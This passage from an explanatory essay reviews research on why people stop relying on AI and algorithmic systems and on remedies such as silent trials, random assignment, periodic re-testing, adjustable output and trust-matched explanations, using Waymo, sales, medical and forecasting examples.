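Those rides kept producing evidence about the cars' general safety, and not all of it came from the company. In July, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a comparison covering roughly 50 million driverless miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds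 lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

A good overall crash record doesn't show that the cars can handle a closed freeway lane. If the record differs this much between two cities, it may differ even more between ordinary streets and freeway construction zones. California banned the cars only from the kind of road where they had repeatedly failed, and let them keep driving where their record was good. Someone who looked only at the crash statistics might think the state had overreacted to a few vivid incidents.

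The pause also kept the company from collecting most of the evidence that could justify ending it. To be 95% confident that a car mishandles fewer than one in 1,000 freeway closures, engineers would need to see it handle about 3,000 without a mistake. Cars on city streets won't encounter those closures, so the company would have to test on freeways with a person at the wheel or rely on simulations that might miss whatever confused the cars.

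Waymo returned from its first pause after about two months. Under the missing-feedback view, an office worker who gave up on a chatbot would stay away much longer. Waymo makes its own system, so it can investigate a failure and has a strong commercial reason to fix it. A company that rents an AI tool can switch suppliers or go back to doing the work by hand, and may never learn whether the maker fixed the fault.

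## Remedies that supply the missing results

While Waymo kept its cars off freeways, it could learn little about how they handled closed freeway lanes. Most people and companies that have stopped using an AI system can get new evidence about it more easily. If they avoid a good system mainly because they no longer see its results, showing them those results should bring many of them back.

### Feedback about strangers

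The cleanest test of this idea concerns trust in people rather than machines. In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) showed participants short videos of strangers and asked whether they would trust each one with money. According to *The Trust Gap*, Dean's summary of the experiment, the 120 participants watched 56 videos. For each, they could keep €7.50 or give it to the stranger, which raised the sum to €30. The stranger then either split it equally or kept it all. About 80% of the strangers shared, so someone who trusted everyone would have averaged €12 per decision.

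Participants expected only 52% of the strangers to share. Those who then learned every stranger's choice raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70% of the time. Those who got selective feedback or none remained more cynical. Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues later wrote in *Trust as a personal resource* that full feedback made the bias vanish, but 71% is still nine points below the actual rate of 80%.

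Participants with selective feedback learned surprisingly little even though they saw plenty of strangers share, perhaps because they credited their own judgement. Suppose a participant trusts 30 of the 56 strangers and 24 of those 30 share. She would estimate that 80% of people share if she treated the 30 as typical, but only 43% if she assumed that the 26 she turned down would all have kept the money. An office worker who uses an AI tool only for tasks she thinks it can handle could make the same mistake by crediting its successes to her choice of tasks and not to the tool.

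The result may not carry over fully to machines. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people often trust strangers out of politeness. In two of their earlier experiments, only 30% of participants should have handed over the money, given what they expected and how much risk they would accept in a lottery. But 64% did so in one experiment and 56% in the other, apparently because they did not want to insult the other person's character. Because of this politeness, even cynical people get some feedback about strangers. Few people feel they owe a chatbot the same courtesy, so those who distrust one probably see less of how it performs. The participants also had no earlier bad experience with these strangers.

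### Three weeks of forced use

A forced trial is a limited period in which people must use a system, after which they choose freely. *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu and colleagues, describes one at a large online education company in China. The company's sales staff booked trial classes for prospective students aged 4 to 15. For each booking, they could choose a teacher from a list or let an algorithm choose.

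Before the experiment, staff used the algorithm for about a fifth of their bookings. They often used it for weak leads, prospective customers who seemed unlikely to buy, which made it hard to compare the algorithm fairly with their own choices. Suppose that 20% of strong leads and 10% of weak leads buy, whether the worker or the algorithm chooses the teacher. The table shows what a worker with 100 leads would see in this hypothetical case.

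| How she chooses teachers | Strong leads | Weak leads | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, when she decides where to use it | 4 | 16 | 12% |
| By hand, for all her other leads | 46 | 34 | 16% |
| Algorithm, when she must use it for everyone | 50 | 50 | 15% |

The algorithm is exactly as good as she is, but it looks worse until she has to use it for every lead.

The experiment began at the end of May 2019 and lasted three weeks. Of the 171 sales staff, 59 had to use the algorithm for every booking, 53 could not use it, and 59 remained free to choose. The first group no longer saw a list of teachers, only the button. Over the following month, when this group could choose again, the earlier requirement raised its use of the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points compared with the free group.

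This is a large increase for staff who had used it for about 21% of bookings, but they still chose most teachers by hand. Individual reactions varied widely, with one worker's use falling by 42 points and another's rising by 85. Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers, writes in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* that the effect did not fade over time.

Cao says in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that the researchers only wanted a fair test of the algorithm. They had not set out to change anyone's habits. Sales did not differ significantly between staff who had to use the algorithm and staff who could choose. But it saved staff the work of looking for a teacher, so using it more was reasonable even though it didn't significantly increase sales.

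### Learning or habit

People might keep using a system after a forced trial because they have learned that it works, or simply because they have got used to it. To separate the two, Cao and colleagues modelled a worker who decides what share *a* of her leads to give the algorithm. She chooses the share that gives the highest value of

$$E[R(a,v)]-C(a)-H(|a-a_0|)$$

*R* is her reward from sales, which depends on the algorithm's performance, *v*. *E* means that she uses her current beliefs about *v*. *C* is the effort of serving leads. *H* is the discomfort of departing from *a*₀, the share she gave the algorithm in the previous period.

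Everyone in the forced group had an *a*₀ of 100%, so habit should have pushed their later use of the algorithm in the same direction, whatever their results. Learning should have had the largest effect on those who had seen the best results. Cao and colleagues found that workers in the forced group whose sales rate rose more during the trial also increased their use of the algorithm more afterwards. They found no such link in the free group.

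The forced group also began to use the algorithm more for strong leads. This is weaker evidence of learning, because the trial had got staff used to giving the algorithm strong leads as well as weak ones. The main test shows only that learning played a part, so habit could still account for some of the 15.8 points.

Staff who had to use the algorithm may also have credited it with an improvement it didn't cause. Cao and colleagues think members of this forced group probably compared their sales rate during the trial with their overall rate before it. That rate rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points in both the forced group and the free group. Changes in individual sales rates also varied about as much in one group as in the other, so many of the differences between workers were probably luck. Each worker in the forced group made only about 70 bookings during the trial, so an unlucky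 run could still have left some of them with too low an opinion of the algorithm.

### What the forced trial leaves open

Sun describes a vicious cycle in which staff use the algorithm for weak leads, see poor results and then think even less of it. The first step fits the data, but it is doubtful that poor results lowered their opinion. Before the experiment, staff who used the algorithm a lot on one day tended to use it a lot on the next, but how well its bookings sold had no detectable effect on later use. The average worker made little more than one booking a day with it, too few to learn much from. Staff may have distrusted the algorithm from the start, in which case the trial corrected a first impression rather than a belief based on misleading results.

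The experiment also did not isolate the effect of feedback. The forced group used the algorithm, saw its results on strong leads and got used to the button, all at the same time. No group saw a fair record of the algorithm's sales without having to use it, so the trial could not test whether a one-page report would work as well as three weeks of forced use. Using the algorithm took only a click, so practice can't explain much of the trial's effect. A forced trial of a chatbot would be harder to interpret, because people would also get better at writing instructions.

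Thirty of the 171 staff left their jobs during the experiment, but their departures probably don't explain the result. Similar shares of each group left, and the estimated effect was slightly larger when the researchers compared each worker with her own earlier behaviour.

The most important gap is that nobody in the experiment had seen the algorithm fail obviously. A poorly chosen teacher slightly lowers the chance of a sale but doesn't embarrass anyone in front of a client. The employee whose tool invented a growth rate might resent being forced to use it again, understandably so if her summaries go straight to clients. Cao warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressured without understanding why. The earlier break-even rule, which compares a trial's likely benefit with its drawbacks and risks, applies to forced trials as well as voluntary ones.

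### Testing a system without relying on it

An organization can also collect results without asking all its staff to return to the system. The table compares three ways to do this.

| Method | What the organization sees | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Output on current cases that nobody acts on | Time to record and score the output | Some outcomes never become known |
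| Random assignment of some cases | What happens when people act on the output | Worse results in some cases | Serious harm in a single case |
| Scheduled re-tests | The current version's results on saved tasks | Preparing tasks and checking answers | The tasks stop resembling real work |

Shadow running has the longest record in medicine, where researchers call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The researchers had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. From August to December 2020, a separate team recorded its predictions for new patients, while doctors treated those patients without seeing the predictions.

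In earlier tests, the model had an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that didn't. In the silent trial, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as needing surgery. The researchers first suspected that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for this hardly helped. The main problem was that they had developed the model on JPEG images, while the new images were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85. After further training, the model scored 0.91 on another 711 kidneys.

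If doctors had seen the first version recommend surgery for every child, many might never have looked at the repaired one. Shadow running can therefore keep doctors from seeing a glaring failure, as well as reveal an improvement. It can also reveal faults that tests on old data miss, because it uses real files as they arrive.

But because of the same precaution, a silent trial does not improve users' trust. The doctors saw neither the early failure nor the later success. Somebody has to show them the record, and researchers have rarely studied what happens then. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published from 2015 to 2025. They overwhelmingly reported technical scores such as AUROC. Far fewer reported checking the output against what turned out to be true in the clinic, and they included relatively little discussion of how people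 would work with the system.

The usual sequence for testing medical AI deliberately separates the two questions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, for instance, recommends running a model silently first, then showing its output to doctors and studying when they overrule it. The experiment with strangers suggests a useful step in between. Staff could record their own decision, then see the system's answer, and later learn which was right. They would get full feedback without the system influencing any decision.

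Shadow running avoids most of the danger of a live trial, but somebody still has to score output that produces no immediate benefit. In American medical research, this kind of silent trial typically still needs an ethics review and a formal decision on whether the software counts as a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

### When acting on the output changes the outcome

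Shadow running works well for the employee's summaries. The growth rate in a market report is the same whether or not anyone uses the summary, so she can check every figure. Shadow running works less well when the outcome depends on what people do.

The silent trial in Toronto already had a mild form of this problem. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to relieve the obstruction, which was partly the surgeons' decision. If the model had been right and the surgeons wrong, the researchers would have scored the disagreement as the model's error. A silent trial scored this way can show that a model agrees with experts, but not that it outperforms them.

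Sometimes the outcome never appears. A bank, for example, can't see whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) also finds it in admissions and health care. Running a new scoring system in the background doesn't solve it, because loan officers still decide who gets a loan. Records of accepted applicants don't solve it either, because officers may have accepted them for reasons they never wrote down.

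The hardest cases are those where acting on a prediction makes it wrong or makes it come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example of each. A warning that a patient is likely to return to hospital may lead staff to prevent the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies.

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients as likely to be readmitted. During shadow running, when staff don't act on its warnings, 40 of them return. Once staff act on the warnings, they prevent half of these readmissions, and 20 patients return. A manager who tracks the share of warnings that come true will see it fall from 40% to 20% because staff are now using the tool to prevent readmissions. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) borrows the phrase "victims of their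 own success" for such tools.

Now suppose a different model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 70 of them would die even with full treatment. In shadow running, the other 30 survive, which reveals the model's mistakes. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone it flags, all 100 may die, and every flag will look correct. In this case, shadow running measures the model's accuracy better than live use does.

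Neither record measures how much acting on the output helps. A shadow run of the readmission tool shows that 40 flagged patients were readmitted, but not that extra follow-up would have kept 20 of them at home. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about accuracy scores in general: without data on what happens when people act on the predictions, such evaluations estimate nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or show only the best case.

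The same limit applies to conversations. If a company has a chatbot draft replies to customers but sends replies written by its staff, the customers react only to the staff's replies. The company can check the facts in the chatbot's drafts, but it can't tell whether a draft would have calmed a customer or led them to cancel.

### Giving the system some cases at random

An organization can let people act on the AI's output in some cases and see what happens. Choosing those cases at random makes the comparison fair. The sales staff in China gave their algorithm weak leads and then couldn't tell whether the algorithm was poor or the prospects were. If a computer had randomly assigned one lead in five to the algorithm, those leads would have been about as good as the rest.

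Random assignment also reveals mistakes that a person's or a system's own choices would hide. The bank in the earlier lending example could lend to 50 randomly chosen applicants its system had rejected. It could expect about 40 to repay if the system was the worse type and 25 if it was the better type, a difference large enough that the bank could usually tell which type it had. The test would result in about 10 to 25 bad loans.

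*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) examines a similar choice for insurers. Insurers typically investigate the claims that look most suspicious, which can mislead them about what fraud looks like. The paper recommends choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their estimated fraud risk. Suppose an insurer can investigate only one of three claims, with estimated risks of 60%, 30% and 10%. The usual approach is to pick the first. Under the proposed rule, the insurer would pick the first 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%. In simulations, insurers using this rule appeared to learn correctly over time what fraud looks like, though the paper doesn't prove that they always will.

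In medicine, random assignment can also measure benefit where shadow running can't. Suppose the readmission tool cuts readmissions from 15% of patients to 13%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that reduction, a hospital would need about 4,700 patients with the tool and 4,700 without it. A hospital that discharges 100 patients a day could enrol that many in about three months, and its managers could then attribute the difference to the tool.

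Giving the tool to only some patients is ethically difficult because some will get worse care, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Patients without the tool lose out if it works, and those with it may lose out if it doesn't. Some experiments are out of the question, such as withdrawing treatment from patients at random to test a model's prediction that they would die. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes a substitute when nobody will ever observe whether a patient would have recovered, which is to ask experts what they think would have happened. Because the answers are only informed guesses, the paper scores them separately from cases with known outcomes.

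A small random sample can also miss rare disasters. If a system causes a severe loss in one case in 1,000, 100 randomly assigned cases have a 90% chance of including none. *Hidden Tails* (2026) studies how bad the worst losses could be when an organization sees only some outcomes. It recommends collecting the additional outcomes that would remove the most uncertainty for their cost. A bank worried about a few huge defaults might therefore learn more from checking a few large loans than many small ones.

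Cao's experiment is the best evidence that this kind of arrangement can change reliance, but it required some staff to use the algorithm for everything. Nobody seems to have tested whether sending a small random share of cases to a system would have a similar effect. Staff handling those cases would see new results every week, but perhaps too few to change their minds.

### Re-testing on a schedule

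The easiest remedy for someone who has stopped using a system is to re-test it regularly. She saves a set of tasks with known answers and gives them to the current version every few months. The employee could keep 20 old market reports whose figures she has already checked. Suppose her tool used to summarize half of such reports correctly and now summarizes 95% correctly, and she decides to start using it again if it gets at least 16 of the 20 right. The old version would pass less than 1% of the time, and the new one more than 99% of the time.

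Small improvements are much harder to detect than large ones. If a tool's success rate rose from 80% to 90%, a user would need more than 80 reports to have a good chance of noticing the improvement while rarely seeing one that isn't there.

How often she should test depends on what each test costs and what she loses by not noticing an improvement. If the chance of an improvement is the same every month and the test is reliable, the best interval is roughly

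$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2CM}{G}}$$

*C* is the cost of a test, *M* is the average number of months until the tool becomes good enough, and *G* is what she loses each month she doesn't use it after that. If she tests every *T* months, she will run about *M*/*T* tests before the tool is good enough, and then go without it for about *T*/2 months. The formula gives the interval that minimizes the total cost of testing and delay.

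Suppose a test costs $300 of a worker's time, a useful tool would save her $400 a month, and she expects one to appear in about a year. She should test roughly every four months. If software can run the test for $30, she should test about every six weeks. If one $300 test serves 40 colleagues who would each save $400 a month, the best interval is about three weeks.

Re-tests can also mislead unless the employee runs the tasks through the product she would actually use and replaces old tasks as her work changes. Where people acted on an earlier version's output, their actions affected the outcomes in the records. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) warns that retraining a model on such records can bias it, and the same problem can distort a test. If a hospital's old tool flagged a patient and extra care kept her at home, the record shows only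 that she didn't return. A new version that correctly rates her high-risk will look wrong.

There is little evidence on how organizations re-test AI systems, and even less on whether re-tests lead people who stopped using a system to use it again. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI after its introduction, found limited direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models. The closest evidence on reliance comes from the crowdfunding experiment, in which news of earlier users' winnings increased use of an algorithm, but the participants had never given up on it.

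### Honest feedback about a poor system

Better feedback should reduce people's use of a system that performs badly. If the employee's re-test shows that her tool still invents figures, she should keep avoiding it, and the test was still useful. A company that judges these remedies only by how many people return to the system will wrongly count this result as a failure.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* shows how much feedback can help people distinguish a reliable AI assistant from an unreliable one. Participants discussed science and logic questions with an assistant that was either always right or always wrong. When they learned the correct answer after each question, they came to accept the reliable assistant's advice 67% of the time and the unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the reliable assistant's advice 38% of the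 time and the unreliable one's 48% of the time. Feedback helped mostly by exposing the unreliable assistant, since reliance tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of errors.

Even then, the remedy did not fully work. In the first experiment, the last question was one participants had been unsure about. After seeing the assistant get four questions wrong in a row, 61% still adopted its answer to this one, compared with the roughly 40% that the researchers would have expected by chance. Participants also struggled to tell why the assistant was wrong, rating honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely even though the researchers had instructed the assistant to mislead them.

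It is less certain whether feedback improves decisions overall. Berger and colleagues compared studies of people working with AI, some of which revealed the correct answers and some of which did not. In studies with feedback, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and in studies without it they tended to do slightly worse. The difference was clearest when the AI also explained its answers. But none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the ones that provided it may have differed from the others in other ways.

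A good record can also make people careless. In the first experiment with the AI assistants, 96% of the participants who saw the assistant get four questions right and then heard it argue for a false answer to the fifth accepted that answer. An employer who persuades staff to use a system again by showing them its past successes therefore needs to keep checking its output once they do.

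## Remedies that change how errors are read

Someone who weighs a machine's mistakes too heavily may still underrate it after seeing a fair record of its performance. If people judge mistakes too harshly, designers can try to change what people think a mistake means, or give them more control over the output.

Some experiments on these remedies measure how much people say they trust a system, and others measure how much they use it. Only a few test whether people become more likely to follow the system when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong.

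Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time on her own and follows a system on half of her tasks, without knowing which ones it does well. A redesign then leads her to follow it on 70% of them. This raises her accuracy from 70% to 74% if the system is right 80% of the time, but lowers it from 50% to 46% if the system is right only 40% of the time. An experiment that used only the more accurate system would make the redesign look successful, even though the redesign only made her follow the system more often, regardless of its accuracy.

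### Letting people adjust the output

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people had to accept all of a model's forecasts or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its answers. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how well high school students had done on a mathematics test. They learned that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose between its forecasts and their own. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose it, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

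The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In the second experiment, with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 and 68% for 2. A change of 2 percentiles can't correct much in a model that misses by 17.5, so people seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to fix mistakes.

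Participants who could adjust the model made better forecasts because more of them used it, not because they were good at spotting its errors. In the third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, learned their average error, and then chose a method for ten more. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left it alone (18.2). Those who chose to adjust it without limit missed by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.5.

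Being able to adjust the model's forecasts also improved people's opinion of the model. Participants who had this option in the first round were more satisfied with the process and more confident in the model relative to themselves. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. But the forced group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they hadn't seen how large their own errors would be. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

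People apparently dislike committing to advice they can't change, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person. In a supplementary experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants adjust forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing another person's forecasts by almost as much, from 21% to 41%. Control therefore probably doesn't work by making people more forgiving of machines.

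*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) repeated the main result with a different task. The participants, 157 students at Ostfalia University in Germany, had to forecast a share price that averaged about €100. Of those who couldn't influence the algorithm, 44% chose it, compared with 69% of those who could change its forecasts by up to €5. A third group could instead choose how much weight the algorithm gave to market sentiment, and 58% of them chose the algorithm, which was not significantly more than in the first group.

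Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that control over an algorithm's output reduces aversion more than control over its input. Their data support this only weakly, because a gap between 69% and 58% could easily arise by chance in groups of about 50. Students who relied on themselves earned about €9, while those who used the algorithm earned about €10 in all three groups, so the adjustments had little effect on earnings.

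In the conference poster *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, Kilburn and Jackson (2025) found that being able to customize a decision aid had no significant effect on trust, while prior experience reduced it. The poster's abstract gives no sample size, so it is weak evidence that customization does nothing. It doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which mainly measured choices rather than trust. People may be more willing to use a tool they can adjust, even if they don't trust it more.

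In all the forecasting experiments, the algorithm outperformed most participants, so getting people to use it more was bound to help. None of the experiments tested whether letting people adjust a bad algorithm would also make them more willing to use it. It probably would if people mainly want a say in the result.

This remedy is also little help to the employee whose tool invented a growth rate. She could already edit everything the tool wrote, but she still stopped using the tool after correcting the slide. Letting people adjust output should help more with systems whose output they must otherwise accept or reject as a whole, such as software that sets a price or a staffing level.

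### Showing that a system improves

Participants in the 2015 experiments thought machines were worse than people at learning from mistakes. In *Watch Me Improve* (2020), Berger, Adam and colleagues tested whether people rely more on software when they see it learn. They asked 452 people to estimate how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day. After eight practice rounds, participants made one last estimate for a bonus, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own.

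The researchers described the adviser either as prediction software or as an industry expert. Some participants had seen its estimates and the true number of calls during practice, while others first saw its advice in the final round. The table shows how far, on average, participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight on the software | Weight on the expert |
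|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 58% |
| Steady errors, averaging 5.5% | 40% | 64% |
| Errors shrinking from 12% to 4.5% | 64% | 55% |

People who watched the software improve relied on it much more than people who saw steady errors, even though the improving software made larger errors on average (6.3%). Each version was off by 4.5% in the last practice round, so the final result can't explain the difference.

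However, people may have relied on the improving software because they expected it to be more accurate next time, and not because they forgave its early errors. Over the last four practice rounds it missed by less than 5% on average, while the steady software missed by more than 5%. If a person's errors and the software's are unrelated, the best weight to put on the software is roughly

$$w=\frac{h^2}{h^2+s^2}$$

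where *h* is the person's typical error and *s* is the software's. People in a pretest missed by 5.5% on their own. The best weight on the steady software was therefore about 50%, and the best weight on the improving software, if it continued to miss by 4.5%, was about 60%.

By this rough standard, participants put slightly too little weight on the steady software and about the right weight on the improving software. Those who had seen no record put far too much weight on the software, so watching it make errors turned strong overreliance into mild underreliance. The experiment included no software that got worse, so it can't show whether people would notice a decline as readily as an improvement.

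*No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern from experiments with 905 people. Participants' preference for humans over AI shrank when both improved, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales. The experiments concerned how people evaluate performance, so they are better evidence about people's opinions of AI than about their use of it.

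In the call-centre experiment, the software got better from one estimate to the next. But an office chatbot usually improves when its maker releases a new version, so a user who corrects an invented figure today may well see another tomorrow. Her employer could show her that the tool is improving by sharing the results of regular re-tests.

### Announcing an update or demonstrating it

A much easier remedy is to tell people that the system has changed. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves as evidence that even a simple notice of an update can help repair trust after failures. But the same notice could accompany a good update or a bad one, so it can restore trust without helping people judge whether that trust is warranted.

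Solomon and colleagues tested whether demonstrations would help people judge updates. They had 280 people train a simple game-playing program, which moved around a board collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the program's moves and the researchers' software produced an updated version. The researchers warned participants who saw a demonstration that an update could make the program worse.

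One group got only a notice and had to accept every update. The other groups watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One of these groups watched them on the board where participants had just made corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update made the program worse overall, people who had watched both versions on the corrected board rejected it only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for people who had watched on the board with the largest difference.

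The demonstration on the corrected board was accurate but too narrow. In the group that had to accept every update, 74% of updates improved the program on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average score across 18 boards. So some updates fixed the problem the user had pointed out but made the program worse on other boards. Similarly, if the employee's company showed her that the new version gets the market report's growth rate right, she would know that this error was fixed, but not whether the tool had become more reliable.

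Participants' ratings did not reveal this problem. They were about equally satisfied with the demonstrations on the corrected board and on the board with the largest difference, and they even thought the corrected board better showed how their feedback had changed the program. A company that surveyed its users' satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer the demonstration that led to better decisions.

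At the end, participants could let the program play for a bonus or play themselves. Among people who had seen the boards with the largest differences, those who let it play had better programs than those who didn't. In the other groups, people's willingness to rely on the program didn't detectably depend on how good it was. Users who keep trusting a program after a bad update are worse off than if they hadn't trusted it, if they would have done better alone.

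The researchers had to know how both versions scored on every board to find the most revealing one. The employee's company could likewise score both versions on her 20 old reports and show her the ones where they differ most. A few extreme cases can make a small change look large, though, so she should also see the total scores. If the tool's maker chose the examples, it would have a motive to leave out those where the new version did worse.

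### Teaching people where a system fails

Users might rely on a system more sensibly if they knew its weak spots. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. An AI gave them advice that was right on eight of every ten reviews and highlighted the words behind each prediction.

Participants judged ten reviews before the training and ten after it. In between, 177 of them did a "debugging" exercise on eight other reviews. This group said whether the AI's advice was right, corrected its highlights, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

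| Participants who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 64% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 67% | 63% |

People who did the exercise rejected more of the correct advice and were no better at resisting the wrong advice. Yet their answers to a trust questionnaire hardly changed, and they still estimated that the AI was right about six times in ten. Measuring only stated trust would not have shown the fall in use.

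Trainers should avoid giving users a bad first impression, according to He and colleagues. Among participants who saw the AI's failures at the start of the exercise, adoption of correct advice fell from 43% to 29%. This drop fits the finding in *When Algorithms Err* that early errors do more lasting damage, but the order of the reviews had no statistically significant effect in their study. The changes also did not differ significantly between trained and untrained participants. Some of the decline may therefore reflect fatigue, since the average session lasted 51 minutes.

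Another possible explanation is the choice of training examples. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise, but on only two in ten in the rest of the experiment. Anyone who took the exercise as representative would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. Trainers need to show many failures so that people learn to recognize them, but they can also tell people how rare those failures are in normal use.

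People may also need a more specific lesson than "the AI can be wrong". Illingworth habitually asks for the original source of every number, so he knows which part of a summary to check and can keep using the rest.

### Explanations that depend on trust

The remedies so far treat all users alike, although some trust a system too little and others too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried matching the help to the user's trust. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses, both with advice from a simulated AI. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

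Without special help, doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when they had first disagreed with it, compared with 40% at other times. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

When a participant's trust was below 5, the researchers then had the AI explain why its answer might be right, and when trust was above 8, why it might be wrong. In both tasks, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance and the opposing ones reduced overreliance. Explanations shown every time worked less well. Among doctors, constant supporting explanations even lowered accuracy.

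The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 30 people in each group. The table covers only cases where the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

| | No explanations | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Final accuracy when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

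People followed more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. This is more convincing evidence of appropriate reliance than an increase in use alone. Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test, a ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance among people with high trust. A message saying the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra reasoning, did not reduce underreliance.

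The groups had only 20 or 30 people each. The researchers also compared moments when participants reported low or high trust. Because an explanation can affect who reports low trust later, those moments may involve somewhat different kinds of people.

In an office, the hardest part would be knowing how much each user trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's record and from users' decisions. None of their methods scored above 0.5 at detecting low or high trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Asking people after every task would work better but would soon annoy them. People who have stopped opening a chatbot also won't see any explanations it gives.

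A company that profits from use could adopt only half of the remedy, reassuring doubtful users but never cautioning confident ones. That would increase use whether the system was good or bad.

The final table shows what researchers have measured for each remedy.

| Remedy | Stated trust | Amount of use | Match between use and performance | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
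| Adjustable output | Mixed results | Rose | Not tested with a poor system | Test-score and share-price forecasts | Strong for use, weak for trust |
| Demonstrated improvement | Preference for humans shrank | Rose | Not tested with a system that got worse | Call-centre forecasts, ratings of work in several fields | Moderate |
| Notice of an update | May recover after failures | Unclear | No sign of improvement | Grid game | Weak |
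| Demonstration where versions differ most | Rose | Possibly rose | Improved | Grid game | Moderate, from one experiment |
| Debugging exercise | Little change | Fell | No improvement | Hotel reviews | Weak, from one experiment |
| Explanations matched to trust | Effect not reported | Rose at low trust, fell at high trust | Improved | Science questions, medical diagnoses | Promising, but from small groups |
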